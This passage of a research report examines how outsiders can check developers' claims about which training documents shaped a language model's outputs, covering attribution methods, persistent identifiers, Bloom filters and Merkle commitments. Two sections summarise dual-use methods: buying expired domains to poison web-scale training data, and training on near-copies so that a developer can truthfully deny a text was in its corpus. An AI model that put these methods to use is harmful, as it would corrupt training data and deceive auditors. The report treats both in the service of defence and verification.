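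Some drop is inevitable with so many more competitors. If one of 300 distractors outranks the right sentence, the reciprocal rank is 0.5. If the same proportion of 19.6 million sentences outranks it, that is about 65,000 sentences, and the reciprocal rank falls to about 0.000015. But a large candidate set doesn't ruin every method, since TrackStar scored 0.365 on the same 19.6 million. The small set was too easy to show how bad TRAK was at this task.

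A developer's report that the top documents state the answer therefore tells readers very little unless they also know how many documents were searched, how the developer chose them, and whether the model was trained on them. Google's model was trained on C4, and the researchers didn't establish that its training data included these Wikipedia sentences, so the test shows how well each method searches, not what the model learned from.

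### What an auditor can learn from code

Much of TRAK's failure came from applying its correction for how confident the model already was once per document. In one comparison, Chang and colleagues got a mean reciprocal rank of 0.001 that way, and 0.122 when they applied the correction to each token. A developer could easily leave this choice out of a written description, and few readers would think to ask about it, but anyone who reads the code can see it.

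An auditor who has the code can see exactly what it would calculate, look for mistakes, and test it on small cases. Cohere provided some of the same assurance without releasing its code, through a comparison with a public program. But an auditor can't tell from the code alone whether the developer ran that version, or on which model and documents.

A precise description of a method can partly make up for missing code. In *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left*, Fuchs used TrackStar's formula to build a toy version for a small network trained on images of handwritten digits. Bergson, a library by Quirke and colleagues at the research organisation EleutherAI, works at full scale. Users specify the model, dataset, queries and options in a short settings file that another group can run. EleutherAI's documentation page *Trackstar* lists the intermediate results Bergson saves, including the versions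 of R calculated from the training data and from the queries, and the mixture of the two. Two groups whose rankings disagree could compare their saved results to find the step where their calculations diverge.

Quirke and colleagues also tested the methods against retraining. They trained GPT-2 on a small dataset 400 times, leaving out different documents, and checked how well each method's scores predicted the results. MAGIC scored 0.983, EK-FAC 0.257 and TrackStar 0.184, where 1 is a perfect prediction. They attribute TrackStar's low score to its gradient compression. TrackStar may do better or worse on a large model's pretraining.

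Bergson's figures for MAGIC and EK-FAC are close to those in earlier papers, which is good evidence that it implements both methods correctly. Chang and colleagues never published such a figure for TrackStar, so outsiders have no equivalent evidence that Bergson's TrackStar behaves like Google's.

The computation required is still an obstacle, though a shrinking one. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents another public library, which on average ran 3.2 times as fast as the quickest competitor in the paper's tests. With four GPUs, it can apply several attribution methods to models of up to 110 billion parameters. The library saves work by choosing, for each layer and operation, the less demanding of two exact ways to represent a gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full table has 16.8 million numbers, but for a 512-token document, two smaller tables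 totalling 4.2 million numbers contain the same information. However, each speed test covered only 512 documents, and C4 has about 700,000 times as many.

dattri-LLM can also record gradients while a model is training, without any change to the training program. A developer could use this to save evidence during the original run instead of reconstructing it from the finished model.

### Repeating the work on another model

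Outsiders can use Bergson to apply TrackStar to any model whose parameters and training data are public. Matlin and colleagues did this with OLMo3-7B and a sample of its corpus. According to MATS, individual documents' scores were too noisy to show which parts of the corpus support which abilities, so the researchers combined scores from many documents.

HCAI-Lab's project page, *Capabilibara*, also provides records of how the lab drew its sample, so an auditor can reconstruct the candidate set. The page reports mixed results from the lab's forgetting experiment, which damaged social reasoning more than forgetting five times as many random documents on the same topic did, but had weaker, absent or reversed effects on the comparison tests.

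Work like this can test a general claim, such as Chang and colleagues' conclusion that the most influential documents often don't state the fact. Finding the same in OLMo3 would make that conclusion more credible. But no result from OLMo3 could confirm or refute that the podcast listing came first for the Cadillac query in Google's model, since the two models differ in their training data and much else.

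An auditor could get closer by training a new 8-billion-parameter model on C4, because Chang and colleagues published their main training settings. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this would take about 1.5 × 10²² operations, which a few hundred modern GPUs could finish within a week. The new model's rankings could still differ from Google's simply because it came from a different training run.

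Using a smaller proxy model in place of the target would take even less compute. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how well scores from a proxy predict the results of retraining the target model on different parts of its data. With GPT-2 as the target, TRAK scores from GPT-2 itself had a correlation of 0.169 with those results. The correlation was 0.165 for scores from a related model two-thirds the size, and 0.104 for scores from one with 3% of GPT-2's parameters.

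The proxy has to resemble the target in design. When the target was an image classifier, a proxy of the same design scored 0.32, but a much simpler kind of network scored 0.05. Training a proxy to imitate the target's outputs made little difference, so an auditor who guessed a commercial model's design wrong couldn't make up for it by querying the model. Zhang and colleagues also assume the auditor has all of the training data, so their approach could work for C4 but not for Cohere's corpus.

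Even a good proxy gives little evidence about one particular model. In another of their experiments, scores from GPT-2 before it had trained on the dataset predicted the results slightly better than scores from the fine-tuned version (0.182 against 0.161). So an auditor whose proxy agrees with a developer's ranking may have learned only that the documents suit the query. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that their measure assesses scores for a type of model and can't show whether the scores are right for a single trained copy.

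### Changing the documents and training again

A more direct way to test whether certain documents gave a model an ability is to replace them and repeat that part of the training. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) described a procedure for this and tried it on two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They picked questions that a model had just learned to answer, found related documents in the data it had trained on immediately before that point, and swapped them for unrelated ones. Then they took the copy of the model saved before that stretch of training and trained it on the altered data.

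In one experiment, the TrackStar researchers used BM25 to choose 1,000 documents for each question. When they replaced those documents, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the selected questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 84.8% to 46.8%. That was still above the 26.9% it would have scored by always choosing the most common answer, so the model relied heavily on the documents but also drew on other sources of knowledge.

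The results were similar for simple facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. Removing the documents that mention both names in a fact lowered accuracy but still left it at least 30 points above the corresponding baseline. The learning disappeared only when the researchers removed every document that mentioned either name, which was up to 44% of the data.

Keyword search looks more powerful here than in Google's one-step test, but the two experiments measure different things. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced thousands of documents at once, early in training, when the model was just learning the answers, whereas Chang and colleagues added one document at a time to a finished model. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest trying the recipe with documents chosen by influence scores, which would be a good test of TrackStar, but they didn't do so themselves.

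To run it on Google's model, an auditor would need copies of the model saved during training, the optimizer's internal state at each point (the running averages it uses to adjust each step), and the documents in their original order. Ai2 provides all of this for OLMo 2, whereas C4 supplies only the documents. The auditor would also have to repeat every run several times. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they trained from the same saved copy on identical data, which they attribute to how training is split across GPUs. That noise could easily hide a small effect from a handful of documents, unless the developer has set up training so that others can replay it bit for bit.

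## LAION's image links: publishing identifiers instead of content

Readers can look up the documents in Google's TrackStar study because C4 contains the text itself. Developers who can't distribute content can instead publish identifiers, such as web addresses, that readers can use to fetch it themselves. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, did this with billions of images, and other researchers have since measured how often the links in its lists and similar ones still lead to the original content.

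### A dataset made of links

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) explain in *LAION-5B* how they compiled LAION's largest list, which covers 5.85 billion images. They collected image addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with each image's alt text, the description a page supplies for people who can't see the image. They downloaded the images, used a model called CLIP to score how well each one matched its alt text, and discarded about 90% of the roughly 50 billion pairs. For each remaining pair, they published an ID number, the image's address, the alt text, the image's size and a few automatic scores, including one for how likely the image was to be explicit. They didn't publish the images or keep the raw data.

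To rebuild the dataset, a user runs a program such as img2dataset, which requests each address and stores whatever comes back with its caption. Schuhmann and colleagues estimated that ten machines could fetch all of LAION-5B in a week, but they didn't guarantee that the images would stay online. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) points out that such lists don't record which page an image appeared on, so an image that has moved is hard to find.

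### How copies diverge

CommonPool is a similar list that other researchers compiled in March 2023, when every link on it worked. Two years later, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) tried 12.8 million of the links for *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, and 21.4% failed. About a third of the failures were dead links. In another 19% of the failures, the web server refused the request, but some of those images opened normally by hand, so the servers were probably blocking the download program.

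By April 2026, the loss was slightly higher. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) tried 371.8 million links from DataComp, the project that produced CommonPool, and 23.9% failed (*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*). They also rejected 129.8 million images as too small. A group with a lower size limit would have kept many of these, so two groups can end up with very different copies even if they download them on the same day.

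A program can count the links that fail, but changed images are harder to notice because the download appears to succeed. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) compared a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M, an older dataset of image links, with a new download from 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals.

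Some users replace images they can't find with others. Incidents1M is also a dataset of links, and *Theia* (2026) describes a program that rebuilds part of it by drawing a new link whenever one fails, until it has exactly 100,000 images. Two groups that ran this program a year apart would report the same number of images but wouldn't have the same dataset.

Sometimes a complete copy exists but its owner won't share it. *CountCLIP* (2024) tried to repeat a study that used images from LAION-400M, LAION's earlier list. At least 30 of the 540 images in the study's test set had disappeared. The original researchers still had the files, but their company's policy didn't allow them to share them.

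Social media researchers had faced this problem years earlier. Twitter's rules let them share large datasets only as lists of tweet identifiers, which others could use to request the tweets again. In *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, Zubiaga (2017) tested how many tweets could still be retrieved from 30 datasets, totaling 147 million tweets, collected between 2012 and 2016. In May 2016, 81.4% of the tweets were still available, though for some datasets it was below 70%. The remaining text was still largely representative of the original, but details such as follower counts had changed.

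That may be good enough for research on how people discussed an election, but attribution evidence usually concerns particular documents. Suppose a developer publishes links to a query's ten most influential documents, and each has a 78.6% chance of working after two years, as in CommonPool. If the links fail independently, the chance that all ten still work is

0.786¹⁰ ≈ 0.09

Hosting copies would solve this. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) provides hosted copies because its maintainers understand the images to be in the public domain, but a developer whose corpus contains many copyrighted pages usually can't do the same.

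### Buying an expired link

One advantage of a tweet identifier over a web address is that nobody can replace a deleted tweet with something else. Domain names are effectively rented, so when the owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and choose what all its old addresses return.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked for expired domains in ten datasets of links. These domains had hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 6.48% of those in a dataset from 2010. Many were for sale. A buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year, and at least 0.05% for $1,000.

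An attacker would need far fewer images. The researchers simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They also bought six domains from each dataset, set them to return only error messages, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack.

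An auditor should worry about this even if the training data were clean. If a developer publishes the address of an influential page and the domain later expires, a stranger could buy the domain and post a page that contains the answer to the query, which would make an honest claim look false. A dishonest developer could also replace the page to make a false claim look true. The auditor couldn't detect either change from the address alone.

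### Adding a hash to each link

Carlini and colleagues proposed that the compilers of a list publish a content hash of every file. The user's program then hashes each download and discards any that don't match. The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and all three parts of LAION-5B, now provide hashes, and the researchers added an optional hash check to img2dataset.

The drawback is that harmless changes also break the match, and websites often re-encode, crop or resize their images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, a strict check would have discarded 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images still online. A perceptual hash, which gives similar codes to images that look alike, would keep more of them, but an attacker can alter a poisoned image until it passes.

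The timing of the hash also matters. LAION (2024) says it computed the hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023, after Carlini and colleagues had described the attack. That was about a year after it finished collecting the data, and it hadn't kept the raw files. A match may therefore show only what an address returned some time after collection. It can't show what the developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on parts of LAION-5B, had downloaded for the version they released in 2022.

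Even without hashes, the list is good evidence of which images the developers might have used, but weaker evidence of which they did use. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) required a set of images that Stable Diffusion had definitely trained on. It reports that about 10% of the links were dead and that the presence of every listed image in the training data could not be guaranteed.

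### The abuse images in LAION-5B

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported that LAION-5B included many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, started with links that LAION's own scores marked as probably explicit. He submitted them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with fingerprints of known abuse material, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection verified matches, so the researchers never had to look at the images.

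In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel said the analysis was possible only because LAION had been open about its data. He suspected that models with private training data had the same problem to varying degrees. His audit of LAION was still incomplete, because about 30% of the addresses he checked were already offline. That share is probably higher than for the whole list, since hosts have more reason to remove abuse images than other images. People who had downloaded the data earlier may have trained on abuse images that he could no longer find.

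Anyone who had the list could also use it to find the images. Thiel explained to Hendrix that removing the abuse links could make this worse, because people could see in the dataset's public change log exactly which ones LAION had deleted. LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. It had compared its hashes from 2023 with lists from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. It also deleted tens of millions of other entries that its filters had flagged as probably explicit or suspicious, so nobody can easily pick out the abuse links by comparing the two versions.

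None of this affects copies of the old list that people had already downloaded. A developer that publishes the addresses of influential documents takes a similar risk on a smaller scale. It should screen the pages first, because it can't take the addresses back.

### Which identifier to publish

Developers of language models have an easier task than LAION, because Common Crawl saves the text of web pages but few of their images. An auditor can often read the archived copy after the live page is gone, if the identifier points to that copy.

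| Identifier | What an auditor can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Whatever the page contains today | The page may have changed or disappeared |
| Web address with crawl date | An archived copy from about that date | There may not be one |
| Common Crawl record locator | The page as the crawler saved it | It works only for pages from Common Crawl |
| Row number in a public dataset | The text, if the dataset contains it | Rows can move between versions |
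| Developer's internal number | Nothing without access to the corpus | Outsiders can see only when a number recurs |

A crawl date may not be enough to recover the original content. When Hong and colleagues looked up 1,000 of their failed image links in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, they found records for only 21.3%. Archives may cover text pages better, but a Common Crawl locator avoids the search by giving the archive file and the page's position within it.

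A row number in LAION-5B leads only to an image link, whereas one in C4 leads to the text itself. The developer also has to name the dataset version, because deleting rows changes the position of those that remain, and LAION has deleted millions. Giving each row a permanent ID solves the problem of shifting positions.

Internal document numbers have some value if the developer publishes them for many queries. From the numbers alone, outsiders could have seen that one document in the Cohere study ranked high for many arithmetic queries, but not that it was a worksheet. The numbers could also be useful in a lawsuit if a court gave an expert access to the corpus.

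### One record, checked step by step

Suppose a developer wants to identify a page that explains how to multiply speed by time, like those in the earlier example about a train. It could publish this invented record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | Common Crawl, April 2019 |
| Archive file | Number 123 |
| Position in the file | 9,412 bytes, starting at byte 48,210,377 |
| Cleaning program | Version 2.1 |
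| Character range | 2,049 to 4,115 of the cleaned text |
| SHA-256 hash of those characters | 3b7e…c41a (shortened) |

The auditor downloads the 9,412 bytes and unpacks them to get the page as the crawler saved it, then runs the cleaning program on the page, extracts the 2,067 characters in the range and hashes them. If the result matches the published hash, the auditor has exactly the text that the developer hashed, even if the live page has gone or someone else has bought the domain.

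Such a record strongly supports interpretation, because the auditor can read the passage and its surroundings. It is much weaker evidence of presence in the training data, because anyone could create one for any page in Common Crawl, including a page that the developer filtered out before training. The record supplies one input to the computation, but the auditor also needs the model's parameters and the scoring code.

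Unlike a single record, records for the whole candidate set would help outsiders check selection and coverage. They could read documents the developer chose not to print and see which public pages were missing. At about 100 bytes per record, a list of 5 million documents, the number in the Cohere study, would take up only 500 megabytes. The auditor would still have to trust that the developer had scored every document on the list.

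### Why the processing steps matter

The record is of little use without the cleaning program. A saved page contains the article along with formatting code, menus and cookie notices, and developers remove most of this extra material before training. An auditor who uses a different program can't tell whether a failed match means the record is false or only that the programs differ. The developer needs to publish the exact version of the program, its settings and the order of the steps.

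Some steps can't be repeated with one page alone. To remove duplicate passages, for instance, a program has to compare each page with the rest of the corpus, which the auditor doesn't have. The developer can list which parts of each page it kept, so the auditor can keep the same parts without repeating the comparison.

If a website changes its menus or adverts but not the article, a hash of the cleaned text may still match, whereas a hash of the raw page would fail for the same reason that so many image hashes did.

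Developers also split long pages into documents, and where they split them can change what a passage appears to show. For example, the train problem might fall at the end of one 512-token document and its answer, "150 km", at the start of the next. Without the character range, someone who read the whole page would think that the developer had scored a document containing both, when neither document does.

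Processing matters for images too. CommonPool's download program blurs the faces it detects unless the user switches this off. Two users could therefore download identical files, with identical hashes, but one could train a model on blurred faces and the other could train a model on clear ones.

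## Searching or testing a corpus without receiving it: ROOTS, StarCoder and Data Portraits

Identifiers help only when an auditor can get the text elsewhere, which rules out many licensed books and pages no longer on the web. A developer can let outsiders ask about this text without giving them the corpus, either by running a search engine that returns short extracts or by publishing hashes that people can compare with a passage they already have.

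### The ROOTS search tool

BigScience, an open collaboration of hundreds of researchers, trained the language model BLOOM on ROOTS, a corpus of 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural and 13 programming languages. Only members of BigScience's data group can access the full corpus, though other researchers can apply to join. Everyone else could use the public search engine that Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023) describe in *The ROOTS Search Tool*.

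The tool covers the whole corpus but displays at most 128 words of a document at a time. It replaces personal details such as email addresses with coloured labels, so readers can see that the text contained something private without seeing what it was. Each result includes the document's ID, and some link to the original web page. Users can flag results they think violate someone's privacy or copyright.

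A normal query ranks snippets with BM25, the word-matching formula that Chang and colleagues compared with TrackStar. A query in quotation marks finds every exact occurrence and displays the total. Piktus and colleagues used exact search to look up two Shakespeare quotations. BLOOM completed Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, which appears in at least 47 sources in the corpus, but not a less popular quotation from *Macbeth*, which appears in at least seven. So finding a text in a corpus doesn't show that the model learned it.

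With such a tool for Cohere's corpus, outsiders could have done their own count of the documents that contain the sums from the reasoning queries. They would have needed several searches for each sum, because an exact search in ROOTS must match capitalization and punctuation, and people write the same sum in many ways.

The displayed text can also differ from the training text. BigScience ran a program over OSCAR, a web collection in ROOTS, to remove personal details before training. The copy behind the search tool still contains those details, and the tool removes them from search results with an improved version of the program. An auditor who hashed a displayed snippet therefore couldn't expect the hash to match that of the training text.

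Snippets protect a whole corpus better than they protect a single document. Piktus and colleagues argue that it would be impractical to rebuild ROOTS from them. But Marone and Van Durme (2023) point out in *Data Portraits* that people could extract full documents from an exact-search service by extending their queries. Someone who knew one sentence of an article could search for it, then search for the last words of the snippet, and repeat this until they reached the end of the article.

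Users of a hosted search have to trust the host to return every match. Approved researchers can compare BigScience's results with the full corpus, which offers some protection, but a company that showed its corpus to nobody could quietly leave documents out. The host also has to keep the service running, and the indexes for ranked searches alone take up 2.5 terabytes, more than the corpus itself. BigScience's *roots-search* page at one point listed the tool as paused, and a user asked whether it was down for good. The page later displayed a runtime error.

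### Why a verbatim match isn't an influence score

Ai2 runs a similar search for its OLMo models, whose training data anyone can download. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds stretches of a model's reply that appear word for word in the model's training data. For OLMo 2 32B, the system searches 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average reply.

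OLMoTrace is this fast because Ai2 sorted every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, so a program can look up a phrase in about 40 steps, much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. From each point in the reply, OLMoTrace finds the longest stretch of text that also appears in the corpus and doesn't run past the end of a sentence or line. It keeps the longest and most unusual of these, about 23 for a reply of 458 tokens, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then uses BM25 to rank the documents by how well they fit the prompt and the reply.

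This search doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it would find the same matches if a person had written the same reply. An influence score depends on the parameters because it estimates a document's effect on the model.

The earlier train example shows how much search results can differ from influence scores. A search for "150 km" would find documents F to I, which contain the answer. In the first ranking, those documents' scores add up to 0, and H and I made the answer slightly less likely. The search would miss A to E, the explanations that had the most influence, unless one of them used the same figure.

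Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn readers not to treat the documents as causes of the reply. They chose word-for-word matching because influence functions take too much computation for trillions of tokens. They assume that documents that share the reply's wording are likely to have influenced it. This is reasonable for quotations, but the shutdown query from Grosse and colleagues showed that it works poorly for ideas.

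A search is still a good way to find documents that an attribution study should account for. OLMoTrace found one step of a competition maths problem, a calculation with the result 210, word for word in data from the last stage of training. An auditor who found such a document could ask the developer for the document's influence score, even if the developer had published scores only for other documents.

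### How a Data Portrait works

A search engine needs the text of the corpus. Marone and Van Durme wanted people to be able to test for a passage using a small record that contains no text. They use "Data Portrait" to mean any record that lets people check whether a text was in a training corpus, and they built one for the Pile, a popular public corpus.

The Data Portraits program first cuts every document into consecutive pieces of 50 characters that don't overlap. It records the pieces in a Bloom filter, which is a long row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions each turn a piece into a position in the row, and the program sets the bits at those positions to 1 without storing the piece itself.

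To test for a piece, a user applies the same functions and checks the bits at the resulting positions. If any bit is 0, the piece was never added to the filter. If all are 1, the piece is probably in the corpus, but other pieces may have set those bits.

The Pile's filter has about 14 bits per piece. A filter of that size is most accurate with about ten hash functions, which leave roughly half the bits at 1. A piece that isn't in the corpus then matches by accident with a probability of

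(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand. The filter takes up 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the corpus. Reducing accidental matches to one in 10,000 would increase it to about 36 gigabytes.

An auditor doesn't know where the program made its cuts, so the test checks every run of 50 characters in the passage, moving along one character at a time. An exact copy of at least 99 characters must contain one complete piece, but a shorter copy can be split by a cut and go undetected.

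Neighbouring pieces of a document begin exactly 50 characters apart. When several matches in a passage have that spacing, the program joins them into a chain, which makes accidents much rarer. A passage of 2,000 characters has 1,951 runs of 50, so an auditor should expect about two accidental matches even if none of the text is in the corpus. A chain of three could start in 1,851 places. If accidental matches are independent of one another, the expected number of such chains is

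1,851 × 0.001³ ≈ 0.0000019

or about one for every 540,000 passages of that length.

Marone and Van Durme tested the filter on *New York Times* articles from August 2023, about three years after the Pile was created. About 7 in 10,000 runs matched by accident, and no matches formed a chain. In a small test with equal amounts of old and new text, they used the filter to sort every passage correctly.

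Some true matches can mislead too. One 50-character match in the new articles was the name of a US government body, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, with its punctuation. A long chain could also come from a software licence or a famous speech, and would then be weak evidence of where the auditor's passage came from.

For attribution evidence, matching short pieces has an advantage over hashing the whole document because it still works on redacted passages like those from the Cohere study. A 2,000-character passage contains about 39 complete pieces. Deleting a username would stop one or two from matching, and the rest would still match.

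### StarCoder's filter and search index

BigCode, another open collaboration, used such a filter for StarCoder, a model that writes computer code. It trained the model on The Stack, a collection of GitHub code with licences that permit reuse, and published a 26-gigabyte filter of the training files along with a BM25 index for searching them (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023, *StarCoder*).

A plugin for the code editor VSCode sends the model's output to the filter and highlights any overlap with the training data. The filter usually takes tens of milliseconds, which is fast enough to check every suggestion. It can't show where a match came from, but the programmer can look up the passage in the search index to find the original file, its repository and its licence.

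BigCode already had a tool called Am I in The Stack, but it only looked up the names of repositories. The filter and index cover the contents of files, and only files that BigCode used for training. They are better evidence of what was in the training data because BigCode first discarded a lot of The Stack, including nearly two-thirds of the HTML files left after it removed duplicates. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues caution that neither the filter nor the index distinguishes protected code from generic code, which thousands of programmers may have written independently.

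BigCode could offer a full search because its licences allow copying. Marone and Van Durme suggest that companies with private corpora, such as OpenAI, could release only a filter. A company could add a search index for auditors it has approved, much as BigScience approves researchers. According to Shen and colleagues, no current policy requires developers to let people test whether a document is in the training data. They add that such access is costly and may reveal how a company prepares its data.

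### Committing to 5 million documents

An auditor of an attribution study also needs to know that the developer chose the candidate set before seeing the scores. A Merkle tree lets a developer commit to the whole list of documents by publishing one short hash.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. If a level has an odd number of hashes, the developer pairs the last one with a copy of itself. Changing a single character in any document changes that document's hash and every hash above it, including the root.

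To prove that C was on the list of ten documents in the train example, the developer reveals C and four hashes, which cover D, the pair A and B, the group E to H, and the pair I and J. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with each of the four in turn, and checks that the final hash equals the published root. *VeriX-Anon* (2026) describes this kind of proof as the usual reason for using a Merkle tree, because it doesn't require showing the other documents.

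The proof stays small even for a very long list. With 5 million documents, as in the Cohere study, the number of hashes halves at each level and reaches one after 23 levels. The developer therefore needs to supply 23 hashes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so the proof takes up

23 × 32 = 736 bytes

If the developer publishes the root before the analysis, it can't respond to an embarrassing result by adding or editing documents in the list without changing the root. The publication date has to come from a source outsiders trust. Xu and colleagues suggest recording it on a blockchain, but a public archive could also work.

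The developer can still choose which documents to reveal. It could publish roots for several lists and later cite only the one that gave the most convenient result. The root also doesn't establish how many documents are on the list. Because of the rule for odd numbers, adding second copies of I and J to the end of the ten documents gives the same root, so the developer should publish the number of documents as well.

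For their record of a training run, Xu and colleagues build the hash tree from document IDs instead of text. Unless the IDs are hashes of the text, a developer could change a document's text without changing the root. Xu and colleagues also stress that their records show whether anyone has altered the evidence, but not whether the developer's calculations were correct. Showing that the listed documents trained the model requires further records from the training run.

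### Plain and salted hashes

Anyone with a document can hash it and look for the result in a published list of plain hashes. This lets an author check for her book without asking the developer, but it also lets other people test guesses about text they have never seen.

Marone and Van Durme acknowledge that hashing gives weak protection when someone can list all the possible texts. Nobody could guess a long, original text exactly, but a standard appointment letter in which only a ten-digit phone number is unknown has just 10 billion possible versions. A single modern graphics card can hash them all in less than a minute.

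Their filter makes such guessing harder. If it stored every overlapping run of 50 characters, an attacker with one match could rebuild the document by guessing one character at a time. Because the runs it stores don't overlap, the attacker has to guess the next 50 characters at once. Accidental matches also hide the right answer. Of 10 billion guesses at the phone number, about 10 million would match by accident. But someone who had narrowed the number down to a hundred candidates would probably find it.

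Researchers have shown that exact yes-or-no answers can expose training data in other settings. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) describes checking a model's output against a Bloom filter to stop it from copying its training text. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) shows that people can exploit filters on a model's inputs or outputs to test guesses about its training data and even extract private cryptographic keys.

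Marone and Van Durme say that a company could in principle release a filter without revealing its exact training data. That is plausible for private documents but not for public web pages, because a competitor could run every page in Common Crawl through the filter to learn which ones the company had kept, and from those work out much of how it selected them.

A developer can prevent guessing by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each document before hashing it, because nobody can test a guess without the salt. To prove what a document contains, the developer publishes its text and salt. Each document needs its own salt, since revealing a shared one would expose every other hash to guessing.

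Salts are useful even if the developer publishes only the root of a Merkle tree. The proof for document C includes the hash of document D, and if that hash is unsalted, anyone who reads the proof can test guesses about D. Xu and colleagues add a random number when they commit to a model's parameters, but not when they hash documents.

With salting, the author can no longer check for her book herself and has to ask the developer, which can refuse. A trusted third party could hold the salts and answer such requests, but someone would have to set up and pay for this service.

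For attribution evidence, salted hashes are usually the better choice, because the auditor mainly wants to check documents that the developer has decided to reveal. Cohere's online demo has about 80 documents. With 32-byte salts, the salts and Merkle proofs for all of them would take up about 61 kilobytes. Redacted passages wouldn't match, but Cohere could hash each paragraph separately and withhold only the paragraphs with private details. (Privacy law may still treat salted hashes as personal data.)

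### Near-copies and proof of absence

Filters that check for whole files can cover very large collections. *Software Heritage content membership filters* offers a 70-gigabyte filter for 29.3 billion files from an archive of source code. But such filters find only exact copies. *Fatcat scholarly-file bloom filters* covers about 122 million files, mainly academic papers, and warns that its filter often misses papers from behind publishers' paywalls, because some publishers put a different watermark in every download.

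Hashing 50-character pieces can detect copies with small edits, but not paraphrases or translations. Shorter pieces would catch more partial copies, but they would also match unrelated text. Marone and Van Durme found that in a large part of the Pile, about 1.6% of 50-character pieces also appeared elsewhere, compared with 79% of ten-character pieces.

Near-copies are especially troublesome for claims that depend on absence, such as a developer's claim that a model couldn't have copied an answer because the corpus doesn't contain it. The tools differ in how much a search that finds nothing proves.

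| What the developer provides | If the test finds the text | If the test doesn't find it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted search | The host's copy contains it, and readers see some context | The text is absent, has different wording, or the host left it out |
| Bloom filter of 50-character pieces | A chain of matches makes it very likely that the text went into the filter | No exact copy went in, if the passage has at least 99 characters |
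| List of plain hashes | The exact document is on the list | No exact copy is on the list |
| Merkle root with proofs | The exact document was on the list when the developer published the root | Nothing, since an ordinary tree offers no proof of absence |

A Bloom filter therefore gives good evidence that a long passage is absent, but a sum such as "5 − 3 = 2" is much too short for it, so an auditor needs a search engine instead. *Zk-SNARK for String Match* (2025) points to a special kind of Merkle tree that can prove a text is absent. The text's hash determines the only place it could be in the tree, and the developer proves that this place is empty. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes certificates of a training run that would let an auditor check whether the developer had used a given text.

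Proving that a text is absent from the corpus wouldn't rule out that the model learned it from similar text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete about 40% of the passages. Some passages had survived in near-copies or shorter fragments, and others were predictable patterns such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%.

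They also showed how someone could exploit this deliberately. They built fine-tuning datasets that shared only short fragments with a chosen text, and models trained on these datasets could still complete the text word for word. A dishonest developer could do the same and then truthfully prove that its corpus did not contain the text.

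## Publishing every score: what it reveals, how scores can be falsified and how they can be verified

A Merkle root can fix the list of documents that a developer scored, but it contains none of the scores. Developers usually publish scores only for the few documents they print. They could instead publish the full score distribution (every score in the candidate set) without releasing any text. A developer that does this can't leave out awkward results, but it can still publish false numbers, and outsiders who have neither the model nor the corpus have few ways to detect them.

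### What readers could do with every score

In the Cohere study, Ruis and colleagues released the correlation between every pair of queries, but not the 5 million pairs of scores behind each one. A hypothetical case shows why the scores matter. Suppose that the scores for two slope problems are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, except for ten documents that score 500 on both problems. The correlation would be about

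(10 × 500²) / (5,000,000 + 10 × 500²) ≈ 0.33

The real average for slope problems on the 7B model was 0.32, which would be much weaker evidence of a general procedure if it came from ten documents than if it came from the whole candidate set. With the scores, a reader could remove the ten documents and recalculate in seconds, or correlate the ranks instead of the scores so that no document counts for much more than those ranked next to it.

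A single correlation can hide differences between positive and negative scores. Ruis and colleagues report a correlation of 0.35 between the scores for two control queries with very different completions. The correlation was only about 0.2 among positive scores (documents that made the completions more likely), but 0.44 among negative scores (documents that made them less likely). Readers can't check whether the same is true of other pairs.

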